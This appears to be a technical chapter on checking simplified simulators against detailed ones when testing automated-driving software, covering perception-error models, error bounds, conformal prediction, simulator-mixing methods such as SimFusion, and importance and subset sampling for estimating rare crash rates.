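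In simulations of a pedestrian stepping into the road, a vehicle using the camera-only error model came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of 500 runs. It never came that close with the lidar or all-sensor models. The camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others but put the pedestrian in the wrong place, so comparing detection rates would not have revealed the problem. The error model never produces false detections, so it cannot show whether the vehicle brakes for cars that are not there. The recordings also had only two checked positions a second, too few to measure losses of detection shorter than half a second.

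According to Piazzoni and colleagues, Innes and Ramamoorthy argue that realistic images are unnecessary if the errors reaching the planning software have the right distribution. This is true, but the condition is hard to meet because the distribution includes how each error depends on the previous one.

### Why persistent errors matter more

Most driving software tracks objects over time, so it can keep following an object that it fails to detect in a single frame. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a tracker that drops a car after nine consecutive misses. In its example of a stopped car ahead, five more misses, for a total of 14 in a row, lead to a crash.

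The camera in the earlier example misses the merging car in 10% of frames, either independently or in runs caused by spray. If the misses are independent, the chance that any given 14 consecutive frames are all misses is 0.1¹⁴, or one in a hundred trillion. If spray makes a miss follow a miss with probability 0.8, then a miss must follow a detection with probability 0.1 × 0.2/0.9, or 2.2%, to keep the overall rate at 10%. The chance of 14 misses is then 0.1 × 0.8¹³, or about 0.55%. This model of spray is a two-state Markov chain, in which the probability of a miss depends only on whether the previous frame was a miss. Runs of misses last five frames on average, compared with 1.1 if misses are independent.

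An error model without memory can't reproduce the tendency of errors to persist from one frame to the next. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) replaces the camera software of a taxiing aircraft with a table of how often the software mistakes one position for another, estimated from 11,108 samples. The table gives the right error rate for each position, but the simulation draws each frame's error independently of earlier errors.

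In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) varied the frequency and duration of missed detections separately while Apollo followed another vehicle. More frequent detection reduced collisions only up to a detection rate of about 75%. The length of the longest interval without detection mattered much more, and the vehicle could avoid a collision even at low detection rates if these intervals were short. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) reports collisions in 27.3% of simulated motorway runs in which the car ahead went undetected for more than 0.4 seconds.

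Cut-ins are a partial exception. In another of their tests, Piazzoni and colleagues made the software repeatedly lose track of a pedestrian crossing the road and treat each detection as a new object. The software could not estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it failed to predict the crossing and did not brake. They suggest the same could happen in a cut-in, where the other car also starts outside the vehicle's path. A perception-error model for cut-ins must therefore include frequent short losses of tracking as well as long gaps in detection.

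An error model can also be an abstraction. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) divides the distance to an obstacle into bins and gives each bin a range of detection probabilities instead of one value. If the software detects the obstacle in 190 of 200 frames, the 95% confidence interval is about 91% to 98%. The method widens this interval by the amount that the detection probability changes within the bin, then computes the collision probability for the worst values in every range. In a test with known detection probabilities, the computed range always contained the true safety probability. Without the widening, it did so only for very narrow bins. But the test drew each detection independently, so it did not examine misses that persist across frames.

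Such ranges apply to the conditions in which the engineers collected the data. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate model for each environmental condition. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) use data from a new environment to calculate the probability that the environment lies within the old ranges.

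### Choosing what to leave out

A reduced model can omit anything whose effect is too small to change the verdict. Brake build-up changes the required gap by 2 metres, so a model without it is adequate for cut-ins with 10 metres to spare but not for those with only 1 metre.

If an omission could change verdicts, it should at least err on the safe side. Which side is safe depends on the requirement. A model that overstates the delay overestimates the risk of hitting the car ahead, but it underestimates the risk of being hit by a following lorry, because the lorry's driver has more time to react. To check both requirements, the developer may need two reduced models with opposite errors.

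The time a reduced model saves depends on how slow the part it replaces is. Suppose a 28-second run consists of 18 seconds for sensors and perception, 8 for planning and 2 for vehicle physics. Even an instant physics model would save only 7%. Replacing the sensors and perception with a perception-error model would cut the run to about 10 seconds, and any large further saving would have to come from the planning software.

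A faster reduced model doesn't help if it leaves out the causes of failure. Sorokin and colleagues also searched for dangerous cut-ins with a simpler simulator, which gave the driving software the exact positions of other vehicles and computed the car's motion with a kinematic bicycle model. Each search covered about 610 cut-ins, nearly twice as many as in CARLA. Six searches with the simpler simulator found no failures that CARLA confirmed, whereas searches in CARLA found 129 on average.

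### Replacing the AI system itself

Reductions also differ in how much of the system under test still runs:

| Reduction | Perception software | Planning software |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler tyres or brakes | runs | runs |
| Perception-error model | approximated | runs |
| Exact positions from the simulator | bypassed | runs |
| Surrogate for the whole run | approximated | approximated |

Simplifying the tyres changes the AI system's surroundings, but the real software still makes every decision and can still do something nobody expected. A surrogate for the software can only interpolate between behaviours that occurred in the runs used to build it. If a fault makes the software ignore motorcycles at one angle, and none of those runs included that angle, the surrogate will brake for the motorcycle.

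Errors in the surroundings are also easier to bound. Physics limits how far a car can travel in half a second, and an engineer can calculate how much a weaker brake reduces the margin. No comparable law limits how a neural network's decision changes when the gap changes by 10 centimetres. Sorokin and colleagues point out that a surrogate for the whole driving system has to learn behaviour that arises from interactions among perception, planning, control and the surroundings. Such surrogates are useful for finding scenarios that deserve a detailed run, but a pass from one is weak evidence that the software it replaces would also pass.

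A perception-error model lies between these cases, since perception is part of the AI system. It suits software that passes a list of objects from perception to planning. An end-to-end system may have no such list to alter, because a single AI model does everything. Without one, its developer has to generate sensor data for every run or approximate the entire system.

A tyre model remains usable when the driving software changes, as long as the new software keeps the car within the same limits of speed and acceleration. But a surrogate for the software describes only the release that produced its training runs, so after every update the developer has to rebuild it or show that it still matches the software.

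## Validating the reduced model against the detailed one

In the braking example, both formulas are short enough that comparing them by hand revealed the missed failures. For a reduced model of a whole vehicle, the developer has to look for such errors by running the same scenarios in both models. The developer does this to learn which passing results from the reduced model can be trusted without rerunning those scenarios in the detailed one.

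### Paired runs

1. Draw scenarios by a rule fixed in advance, such as 1,000 random cut-ins from the fitted distribution.
2. Run each scenario in both models, with the same driving software and the same initial positions and speeds.
3. Compare the two safety margins and the two verdicts.
4. Repeat the comparison on scenarios that played no part in building the reduced model.

Random draws support statistical claims about ordinary traffic, but few of them lie near the boundary between pass and fail, where the two models' verdicts are most likely to differ. A second set, drawn from scenarios with a reduced-model margin close to zero, can cover that region. The developer should report the two sets separately, because the error rate near the boundary is much higher than in traffic as a whole.

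Small mismatches between the two setups can look like model errors. If the merging car starts to move 0.2 seconds later in one simulator, the delay produces a difference of 1.6 metres at a closing speed of 8 metres per second. Random variation between runs can also look like model error. Amini and colleagues found that tests of driver-assistance software quite often pass on one run and fail on the next in the same simulator. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) attributes this partly to timing between the software and the simulator. The developer should therefore run some scenarios several times on the detailed model. If two runs of the same scenario give margins 1.5 metres apart, a reduced model that always returns the same value must be wrong by at least 0.75 metres for one of them.

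As with calibration data, the fourth step is a weak test if the new scenarios closely resemble the old ones. Building the model without any motorcycle scenarios and then testing it on them shows whether it works beyond the data used to build it.

### What an agreement rate hides

Suppose that 1,000 random cut-ins give these verdicts:

| | Detailed model passes | Detailed model fails |
|---|---|---|
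| Reduced model passes | 985 | 7 (missed failures) |
| Reduced model fails | 5 (spurious failures) | 3 |

The models agreed in 98.8% of cases, but almost all of the agreement came from harmless cut-ins, as in the comparison of simulated and track verdicts. The reduced model missed seven of the ten failures.

Two other rates are more useful. The share of detailed failures that the reduced model misses, here 70%, matters to a developer looking for faults. The missed-failure rate is the share of reduced-model passes that fail in the detailed model, here 7 out of 992 or 0.7%, and it matters to a developer who wants to use the passes as evidence. This rate can be small even if the reduced model misses every failure, because it can't be much higher than the detailed model's failure rate.

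Comparing total failure rates doesn't solve the problem either. The reduced model fails 0.8% of the cut-ins and the detailed model 1.0%, but they have only three failures in common. Wang, Bonakdarpoor and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems*, developed a statistical test for whether two systems meet a requirement with nearly the same probability, and applied it to the start-up time of a full and a simplified model of a Toyota powertrain. Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023), in *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, object that two systems can satisfy this kind of definition while behaving completely differently. Equal rates may be enough for a claim about the total failure rate, but only for the mix of scenarios tested. If the seven failures unique to the detailed model all involve wet roads and the five unique to the reduced model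 all involve dry ones, the two rates would diverge in a rainy month.

### The transfer rule

Margins allow a stronger conclusion than verdicts. Let m_R be the margin of a scenario in the reduced model and m_D its margin in the detailed model. Suppose that the two never differ by more than ε in a stated range of scenarios:

|m_R − m_D| ≤ ε, and so m_D ≥ m_R − ε.

If m_R is greater than ε, the right-hand side is positive, so m_D is positive and the detailed model passes. By the same argument, the detailed model fails whenever m_R is below −ε. Only scenarios with m_R between −ε and ε need a detailed run.

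In the cut-in with a closing speed of 10 metres per second, leaving out the brake build-up makes the reduced margin up to 1.96 metres too high, so ε can be 2 metres. Against the requirement of a 2-metre gap, the margins are:

| Initial gap | Reduced margin | Detailed margin | Conclusion from the reduced model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 m | +0.7 m | −1.3 m | none |
| 17 m | +1.7 m | −0.3 m | none |
| 18 m | +2.7 m | +0.7 m | the detailed model passes |
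| 20 m | +4.7 m | +2.7 m | the detailed model passes |

The first two rows are missed failures, and both have a reduced margin below 2 metres. The reduced margin is never too low in this example, so every reduced-model failure is also a detailed-model failure. Only gaps from 15.3 to 17.3 metres remain undecided. The logical scenario covers gaps from 5 to 60 metres, so at this closing speed the reduced model gives the outcome for all but 2 metres of a 55-metre range.

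The bound holds only over the range where it was established. The two models differ by 0.2v − 0.04 metres at closing speed v, or almost 3 metres at 15 metres per second. A developer who kept ε at 2 metres at that speed would accept a margin of 2.5 metres in the reduced model, although the detailed model misses the requirement by about half a metre. Using 3 metres everywhere would be safe but would send many slow cut-ins to the detailed model unnecessarily.

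The developer can avoid both problems by letting ε vary with the scenario. *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (2025) trains a neural network to bound the gap between a mathematical model and the PyBullet simulator for each state and control input. A controller designed using only the mathematical model failed to meet its requirement in PyBullet, but one designed using the gap function as well met it.

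If the difference between two trajectories is bounded at every moment, the difference between their margins is bounded too. Suppose that the gaps in the two models never differ by more than ε. At the moment when the detailed gap is smallest, the reduced gap is at most ε larger, so the reduced minimum can exceed the detailed minimum by at most ε. Bounding an average, such as the root mean square error, does not guarantee this, because a large error lasting a fraction of a second barely changes the average.

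Qin and colleagues generalize this. If the margins of two trajectories at distance d differ by at most H·d^γ, for constants H and γ, then a reduced margin above H·ε^γ is enough. When the margin is the smallest gap, both constants are 1.

### Where the bound can come from

The proof of the transfer rule takes one line. The hard part is showing that ε is correct.

With complete equations for both models, an engineer can calculate a bound. Suppose that the reduction changes the rate at which a quantity evolves by at most δ, and that an existing error e changes that rate by at most a further L·e. The error after time t is then at most

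(δ/L)(e^(Lt) − 1),

where the e in this formula is the constant 2.718. With δ = 0.1 metres per second and L = 1 per second, the bound is 0.17 metres after one second but 5.4 metres after four. Bounds of this type are often too large to be useful by the end of a run, because they assume that every error makes the next one worse.

Feedback often has the opposite effect, since a controller that holds a following distance also corrects small deviations. Approximate bisimulation can make use of this. Ordinary bisimulation requires two systems to produce identical outputs, which is unrealistic for physical quantities. Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, relaxed it to allow a stated difference. An ε-approximate bisimulation is a set of pairs of states, one from each model, with these properties:

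- The outputs of the two states in a pair differ by at most ε.
- For every step that the first model can take, the second can take a step that leads to another pair in the set.
- The same holds with the two models exchanged.

If the two models' starting states are a pair in the set, matching runs stay within ε for as long as they last. Suppose a controller shrinks the difference between the two models' gaps by a fifth at every time step, while the reduction adds at most 0.4 metres of new difference. If the gaps differ by at most 2 metres now, they will differ by at most 0.8 × 2 + 0.4 = 2 metres after the next step. The pairs of states whose gaps differ by at most 2 metres therefore form such a set, and ε is 2 metres however long the run is.

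The conditions are easier to check than a comparison of complete runs because they concern single steps. Girard points out in *Symbolic Control of δ-GAS Systems* that choosing the best match for a complete run may require knowing the whole run in advance. For safety, the reduced model has to match the detailed model's steps, but the detailed model doesn't have to match the reduced model's. But someone still has to find the set and prove that it works, which is rarely possible for a simulator that runs a large neural network.

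Conformance between sets of reachable states replaces the single number ε with ranges for quantities in the reduced model, such as the delay and the brake force. The developer makes these ranges just wide enough for the reduced model to cover every detailed run. If the worst case within the ranges passes, the detailed model also passes wherever the coverage holds. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, find the smallest suitable ranges by linear programming, a standard method for minimising a weighted sum under linear constraints.

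The type of conformance must suit the requirement. Reachset conformance, which compares the reachable outputs separately at each moment, is enough for "the gap always exceeds 2 metres", but not for "the vehicle never brakes hard twice within five seconds". Suppose the reduced model brakes hard after either one second or three, while the detailed model sometimes does both. Both models can brake hard at the same moments, so their reachable sets can be identical, yet only the detailed model breaks the requirement. Trace conformance rules this out by requiring the reduced model to reproduce each complete output sequence of the detailed one. Simulation conformance, a third type, also requires it to reproduce the internal states, so the developer has to record those as well.

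Lützow and colleagues also calculate how well ranges fitted to n runs cover a new one. If the linear program adjusts d range sizes, the average probability of coverage is at least

1 − d/(n + 1).

With 5 sizes and 500 runs, average coverage is 99%. This average includes lucky and unlucky sets of runs, so a second bound applies to the set actually drawn. In the same example, coverage is at least 95% with confidence above 99.9999%. Raising the 95% to 98% at the same confidence takes about 1,160 runs. The new scenario must come from the same distribution as those used in the runs. If the developer designs the runs to provoke extreme behaviour, the guarantee holds for scenarios designed in the same way, not for those that occur in traffic.

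Conformal prediction needs no equations and no ranges, only paired runs. The developer computes the error |m_R − m_D| in each of n random scenarios and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a coverage of 1 − δ, the bound is the error at position

⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 paired runs and δ = 1%, this is position 1,000 × 0.99 = 990. A new scenario from the same distribution then has an error no larger than the 990th smallest with a probability of at least 99%.

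This is because all 1,000 errors, the new one and the 999 others, come from the same distribution. If they are ranked by size, then, ignoring ties, the new one is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 positions, so it has a 99% chance of being among the 990 smallest. This holds for any distribution of errors and any pair of models, including those with neural networks.

The 99% is again an average over possible sets of 999 runs. For any one set, the true coverage will typically be between 98.4% and 99.5%. The 99% is also an average over scenarios, which is a more serious limitation. If one cut-in in a hundred is very tight, the reduced model could be wrong about every tight cut-in and still satisfy the guarantee. The developer should therefore draw a separate set of tight cut-ins and compute a separate bound for them.

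Qin and colleagues combine this bound with the transfer rule. If the reduced margin is at least c with probability 1 − α, and the error is at most ε with probability 1 − δ, then the detailed margin is at least c − ε with probability at least 1 − α − δ. The two failure probabilities add because, in the worst case, the two failures never occur in the same scenario. For example, if the reduced margin exceeds ε in all but one cut-in in a million, but the error is only known to be at most ε with 99% probability, the developer can only conclude that the detailed model passes at least 98.9999% of cut-ins.

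The experiments also show that a valid bound can be useless. One compared two controllers for a simple simulated car. The first had a margin of at least 0.30 with 95% probability, and the two trajectories differed by at most 0.71, also with 95% probability. The guaranteed margin for the second controller was therefore −0.41, although its measured margin was at least 0.11 in 95% of cases. Another experiment compared two lane-keeping controllers in CARLA that had to stay within 2.25 metres of the lane centre. The bound on the difference between their trajectories, ε, was 1.88 metres. For the result to transfer to the second controller, the first would have had to stay within 0.37 metres of the centre, but many of the runs started further out.

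### The limit of sampling

Suppose the developer randomly picks 299 scenarios that the system passed on the reduced model, reruns them on the detailed model, and finds no failures. By the 3/n rule, the developer can state with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of reduced-model passes would fail on the detailed model.

That may be good enough for choosing which scenarios to study, but it is useless for a target of one failure in a million, where the same rule requires about 3 million detailed runs without a missed failure. At 28 seconds each, those runs would take one computer more than two and a half years. The reduced model would also save no computing time, because 3 million detailed passes bound the failure rate in those scenarios directly. The cut-in target in the earlier example was a hundred times stricter than one in a million.

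Conformal prediction has the same limit. With 999 paired runs, the largest observed error bounds the error in a new scenario with a probability of 99.9%. Higher coverage is impossible with that many runs because it would require the 1,000th-smallest of 999 errors. Covering all but one scenario in a million takes 999,999 paired runs.

To go further, the developer needs an argument about what causes the reduced model's errors. Suppose that the largest error in 999 paired runs is 1.2 metres and that a scenario passes in the reduced model with 10 metres to spare. A missed failure would require an error more than eight times as large as any observed. If the reduced model leaves out only brake build-up and tyre slip, and physics limits their combined effect to 4 metres, the pass is secure and the paired runs serve as a check on that calculation. If the reduced model replaces the perception software,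 no such limit exists. The real software might fail to detect the merging car at all, in which case the 10-metre margin offers no protection.

### Adding the errors of two models

Even a perfect match with the detailed model does not show that the vehicle is safe, because the detailed model has errors of its own. Let ε₁ bound the difference between the reduced and detailed margins, ε₂ the difference between the detailed and real margins, and m_W be the margin in the real world. Then

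|m_R − m_W| ≤ |m_R − m_D| + |m_D − m_W| ≤ ε₁ + ε₂.

With ε₁ = 2 metres and ε₂ = 1 metre, the reduced margin has to exceed 3 metres. For the cut-in at 10 metres per second, the smallest initial gap the developer can accept rises from 17.3 to 18.3 metres. If the bounds hold with probabilities of 99% and 95%, both hold with probability at least 94%.

The bounds of 2 metres and 1 metre add up to a worst-case error of 3 metres. Combining them as √(2² + 1²) = 2.2 metres would treat them as standard deviations of independent errors, but they are worst-case limits, and the two errors may have a common cause. For example, a team that assumes brakes respond faster than they really do may build that assumption into both models. The errors can also cancel, for instance if the reduced model is 2 metres too optimistic and the detailed model 1 metre too pessimistic, but the developer can't count on this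 without evidence. Where track measurements exist, comparing the reduced model with them directly may give a smaller bound than adding the two.

The combined bound, ε₁ + ε₂, holds only where both bounds hold. If ε₁ applies to closing speeds of up to 10 metres per second on any road, and ε₂ to speeds of up to 15 on dry roads, the combined bound applies only to speeds of up to 10 on dry roads. Paired runs cannot reveal an error that both models share, however many there are. If both assume dry-road grip, for example, their results can match on wet roads even though both are wrong.

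Robotics researchers have tested this approach on hardware. *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) measures the gap between a simulator and real robots, adds it to the simulator as uncertainty, and verifies controllers against the widened simulator. It reports that all the controllers verified this way then succeeded on the hardware, which included a four-legged robot. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) reports that the measured gap can be used to tell environments apart, which is a good reason not to reuse ε₂ from one road surface on another. Hardware trials are far easier to repeat with a small robot than with cars in near-collisions.

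### Predicting where two simulators agree

SimFusion, the testing method developed by Sorokin and colleagues, uses paired runs to decide which simulator should run each scenario. The researchers tested two driving systems with four simulators:

| Driving system | Detailed simulator | Reduced simulator | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware Mini | CARLA | A simple simulator with exact object positions | Crossing pedestrian; cut-in |
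| FrenetiX, a motion planner | BeamNG.tech | CommonRoad, in two dimensions | Motorway lane change |

Both driving systems also run on research vehicles. The study took more than 27,000 runs and about 480 hours of computing. The reduced simulators were only 1.8 to 4 times faster than the detailed ones.

In the first phase, the researchers ran 592 scenarios in both simulators and recorded whether the two verdicts agreed. They then trained a classifier to predict agreement from the scenario parameters, such as the speed difference in a cut-in, which is easier than predicting what the driving system will do. In the second phase, they searched for failures with an evolutionary algorithm that kept the most dangerous scenarios, combined their parameters and varied them slightly. Each scenario ran in the reduced simulator if the predicted probability of agreement was above 0.8, and in the detailed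 one otherwise. The researchers confirmed every failure from the reduced simulator in the detailed one.

The two simulators' verdicts agreed in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. The researchers deliberately included many dangerous scenarios, so these rates don't describe ordinary traffic. Only 1.7% of scenarios failed in both simulators, so nearly all of the agreement was on passes.

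The paper is inconsistent about which error was more common. The main text reports more missed failures than spurious ones, but the precision and recall values in a footnote imply the opposite. Those values also reproduce the two reported agreement rates, but with the driving systems swapped. On either reading, the reduced simulators caught at most about a quarter of the failures that the detailed simulators found. A program that marked every scenario as a pass would have agreed with the detailed simulators more often than the reduced simulators did.

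The search results were much better. The table gives the average number of confirmed failures in six searches, with the same time limit for each method:

| Scenario | Reduced only | Detailed only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing pedestrian | 16.7 | 76.2 | 164.0 | 246.8 |
| Cut-in | 0 | 128.7 | 87.7 | 177.3 |
| Lane change | 6.2 | 16.2 | 36.5 | 43.8 |

The surrogate in the fourth column predicts the outcome directly and skips the detailed run when the prediction is clear enough. Across the three scenarios, SimFusion found on average 2.1 times as many failures as detailed-only testing and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate. It used 3,085 detailed runs instead of 4,500, a 31% reduction. The failures it found were also more varied. When the researchers grouped all the failures by similarity, SimFusion had found examples from 88% to 100% of the groups, compared with 60%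 to 83% for detailed-only testing.

Counting the 592 detailed runs that supplied training data in the first phase reduces this saving from 31% to 18%. For Autoware Mini, collecting the pairs took 7.4 hours. Spreading that time over six searches for pedestrian failures raises the average time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds. With only one search, the average would be about 152 seconds, slightly more than the 142 seconds of detailed-only testing. The method therefore saves time only if the developer can reuse the classifier, and an update to the driving software may make that impossible.

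It is also unclear how much the learned prediction contributes to the gains. The researchers compared SimFusion with a version that picks the simulator at random instead of using the classifier. SimFusion found 17% more failures for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX, and they conclude that the gains come from the prediction. But SimFusion averaged 43.8 failures per search for FrenetiX, so the random version averaged about 36, more than twice the 16 found using only the detailed simulator. Most of the gain for FrenetiX therefore seems to come from mixing the two simulators, with a smaller part from choosing well between them.

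The most important result for certification comes from repeating, in the detailed simulator, a sample of scenarios that had passed in the reduced simulator alone. In the pedestrian scenario, 20% of these passes were missed failures, and for FrenetiX 16% were, so passes chosen by the classifier are not evidence of safety. The share would be lower in ordinary traffic, because the search concentrates on dangerous scenarios, but the study does not measure it.

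SimFusion finds failures well but does not estimate how often they occur. In the cut-in searches, 58% of the tested scenarios failed, but this reflects how the search chose them, not how often real cut-ins would fail. SimFusion also checks failures against another simulator, CARLA, so a confirmed failure may never happen on a road, and the method misses real failures that CARLA cannot reproduce.

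### When no simulator counts as the truth

Other studies compare simulators without treating one as the reference. Sorokin and colleagues tested a lane-keeping system in three simulators on the same 70-metre road with three bends. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. Their method, MultiSim, searches for failures by running each scenario in two simulators and favouring scenarios in which the system fails in both. The researchers count a failure as valid if it occurs in all three simulators. 70% of the failures found by MultiSim were valid, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator.

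Digital siblings, an earlier method by Biagiola and colleagues, runs a separate search in each of two simulators and then combines the results. Its share of valid failures was 65%. It wastes more effort because each search can target failures that exist only in its own simulator.

MultiSim and SimFusion both predict when simulators will disagree. MultiSim can skip those scenarios so that engineers don't have to investigate simulator faults, while SimFusion runs them in the detailed simulator. Skipping them is dangerous for certification. If only one of three simulators models spray from a wet road, a late reaction to a merging car caused by that spray will occur only in that simulator, and a rule that requires all three to agree will discard a real failure as invalid.

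## Estimating failure rates with few detailed runs

SimFusion is designed to find failures. Estimating how often they occur is a separate task, which is necessary for a safety case with a target such as 10⁻⁸ failures per cut-in.

### Why a search does not give a rate

The number of failures a search finds depends on how well the search works and when the developer stops it. If a search tests 1,000 cut-ins and 400 fail, the same vehicle might have failed 600 had the search started from shorter gaps. A search that finds no failures is just as hard to interpret, because the scenarios it tested don't correspond to any known share of traffic. De Gelder concludes in his doctoral thesis, *Safety assessment of automated vehicles using real-world driving scenarios*, that searching for failures is not an effective way to prove that a system is safe. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises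 studies that report failure rates without statistical evidence that the rates reflect real-world outcomes.

Adaptive stress testing is a search method that takes probability into account. At each time step of a simulation, a learning program chooses the disturbances, such as an error in the measured position of a merging car. It receives a reward if the run ends in a failure and a penalty for each disturbance, with larger penalties for less probable disturbances. Over many runs, the program learns to cause failures through sequences of disturbances that are as probable as possible.

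For errors that follow a normal distribution, the penalty for an error of z standard deviations is z²/2. A single error of 4 standard deviations has a penalty of 8, while five errors of 1 standard deviation have a total penalty of 2.5. If both make the vehicle hit the merging car, the program selects the five small errors because they are about 245 times as probable. An engineer can conclude that small persistent errors are the more urgent problem. But the failure rate is the total probability of all error sequences that end in a collision, and the method doesn't show how many such sequences there are.

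*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applies adaptive stress testing to a commercial automated truck in scenarios that include a cut-in. It also tries diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model to produce disturbances that cause failures. Both methods found failures where random testing found none. The researchers then used principal component analysis, which extracts the patterns that explain most of the variation in a dataset, to find the sensor errors that the failures had in common. Knowing these errors helps in repairing the perception software. The paper classes both methods as importance sampling, but a set of failures can be used to estimate the failure rate only if each failure also has the right weight.

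### Random sampling

The simplest way to estimate a rate is to draw n scenarios at random from the distribution found in traffic and divide the number of failures by n. If the true failure probability is p, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing this by p gives the relative error, which for small p is

relative error ≈ 1/√(np).

Here np is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, however rare they are. For p = 10⁻⁶, this takes 10⁸ runs, or 89 years on one computer at 28 seconds a run. By the 3/n rule, showing that p is below 3 × 10⁻⁶ takes only a million runs, provided none of them fails.

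The number of runs that random sampling needs doesn't depend on the number of scenario parameters or on where the failures lie. This is its main advantage over the faster methods, which all require some knowledge of where the failures are.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling simulates dangerous scenarios more often than they occur in traffic and then corrects for this with weights. Let f(x) be the probability density of scenario x in traffic and g(x) its density in the simulation. Let I(x) be 1 if the vehicle fails in x and 0 if it passes. The estimate from n runs is

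p̂ = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) I(xᵢ), with w(x) = f(x)/g(x).

If a scenario is ten times as common in the simulation as in real traffic, each occurrence is weighted by one tenth. The estimate is correct on average because multiplying the simulation density g by the weight f/g gives the traffic density f, provided that g is not zero anywhere the vehicle can fail.

Suppose that one cut-in in a thousand is very tight, and that the developer makes half of 200,000 simulated cut-ins tight:

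| | Tight cut-ins | Other cut-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Share of simulated runs | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight | 0.002 | 1.998 |
| Runs | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Failures | 100 | 0 |

The estimate is 100 × 0.002/200,000 = 10⁻⁶. It is based on 100 failures of equal weight, so its relative error is about 10%. Random sampling would have needed 500 times as many runs.

The ideal g would produce only failures, in the same proportions as in traffic. Every weight would then equal p, and a single run would give the exact answer. Constructing this g requires already knowing p, so practical methods approximate g instead. The cross-entropy method, for example, fits a simple distribution such as a normal curve to the worst scenarios found so far, draws new scenarios from it, and repeats.

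Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that making failures more frequent does not by itself improve the estimate, because badly chosen weights can make the estimate vary more than plain random sampling would. In the table, one failure among the other cut-ins would add 1.998/200,000, or about 10⁻⁵, to the estimate and make it eleven times as large.

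Weights also cause problems in long runs, because a run's weight is the product of the weights of all its random choices. Suppose the simulation raises the probability that a neighbouring car cuts in from the natural 0.001 to 0.1 at each of 100 moments. Each moment without a cut-in then has a weight of 0.999/0.9 = 1.11, and a run with no cut-in has a weight of 1.11¹⁰⁰, or about 34,000. If the simulation raises the probability only at the one moment when a cut-in would be dangerous, the same run has a weight of 1.11.

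In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) used this idea to build simulated traffic for testing. The surrounding vehicles usually behave like ordinary drivers, but at critical moments a neural network makes dangerous manoeuvres more likely. The researchers trained the network only on safety-critical data so that the few informative moments would not be lost among long stretches of uneventful driving (Michigan Engineering, 2023). They reported that the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They also tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to surround it with simulated traffic.

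### Subset simulation

Subset simulation needs no sampling density chosen in advance. It writes a rare failure as a chain of more common events, each with a probability of about 10%. If the failure margin is m and the thresholds m₁ > m₂ > … decrease to zero, then

P(m < 0) = P(m < m₁) × P(m < m₂ given m < m₁) × … .

With 1,000 scenarios at each level, the procedure for the cut-in is as follows.

1. Simulate 1,000 random cut-ins and sort them by safety margin. Set m₁ so that the 100 worst lie below it, for instance at 12 metres.
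2. Start from one of these 100 and change its gap and speeds slightly. If the new cut-in is less common in traffic than the old one, keep it only with a probability equal to the ratio of their densities. Then simulate it, and reject it if its margin is 12 metres or more. After a rejection, count the old cut-in again.
3. Repeat this from all 100 starting points until there are 1,000 cut-ins with margins below 12 metres. They now occur in roughly the same proportions as such cut-ins do in traffic.
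4. Set m₂ so that the 100 worst of these lie below it, perhaps at 7 metres, and continue in the same way.
5. When at least 100 of the 1,000 cut-ins at a level are failures, stop and multiply the shares.

If six levels each contribute a factor of 0.1, the estimate is 10⁻⁶. This takes at most 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 simulations, because each later level reuses 100 cut-ins from the level before. If all the cut-ins at a level were independent, the relative error would be √(6 × 0.9/100), or 23%. Random sampling would need over 18 million runs to match that. In practice the error is larger than 23%, because each cut-in resembles the one it came from.

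*From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of test methods carried out with practitioners, recommends this approach for driving systems whose internal workings the tester cannot see. The practitioners said they already used similar techniques, but named scenarios with many parameters as a key limitation. One reason is that randomly changing hundreds of parameters at once nearly always produces a less plausible scenario, so the procedure rejects most changes and keeps counting the same few scenarios.

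### When the sampler overlooks a failure region

The greatest danger in both methods is an estimate that looks precise but omits a whole type of failure. In the importance-sampling example, suppose that the other cut-ins also fail, with a probability of one in a million each. The true failure rate is then about 2 × 10⁻⁶, but a sample of 100,000 of these other cut-ins contains a failure only about 10% of the time. In nine studies out of ten the developer therefore reports about 10⁻⁶ with an apparent error of 10%, and in the tenth at least 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The estimates are correct on average, but each one is either about half the true rate or more than five times it. A developer who applied the 3/n rule to the other cut-ins would state an upper limit of about 3 × 10⁻⁵, which is thirty times the usual estimate of 10⁻⁶ but defensible.

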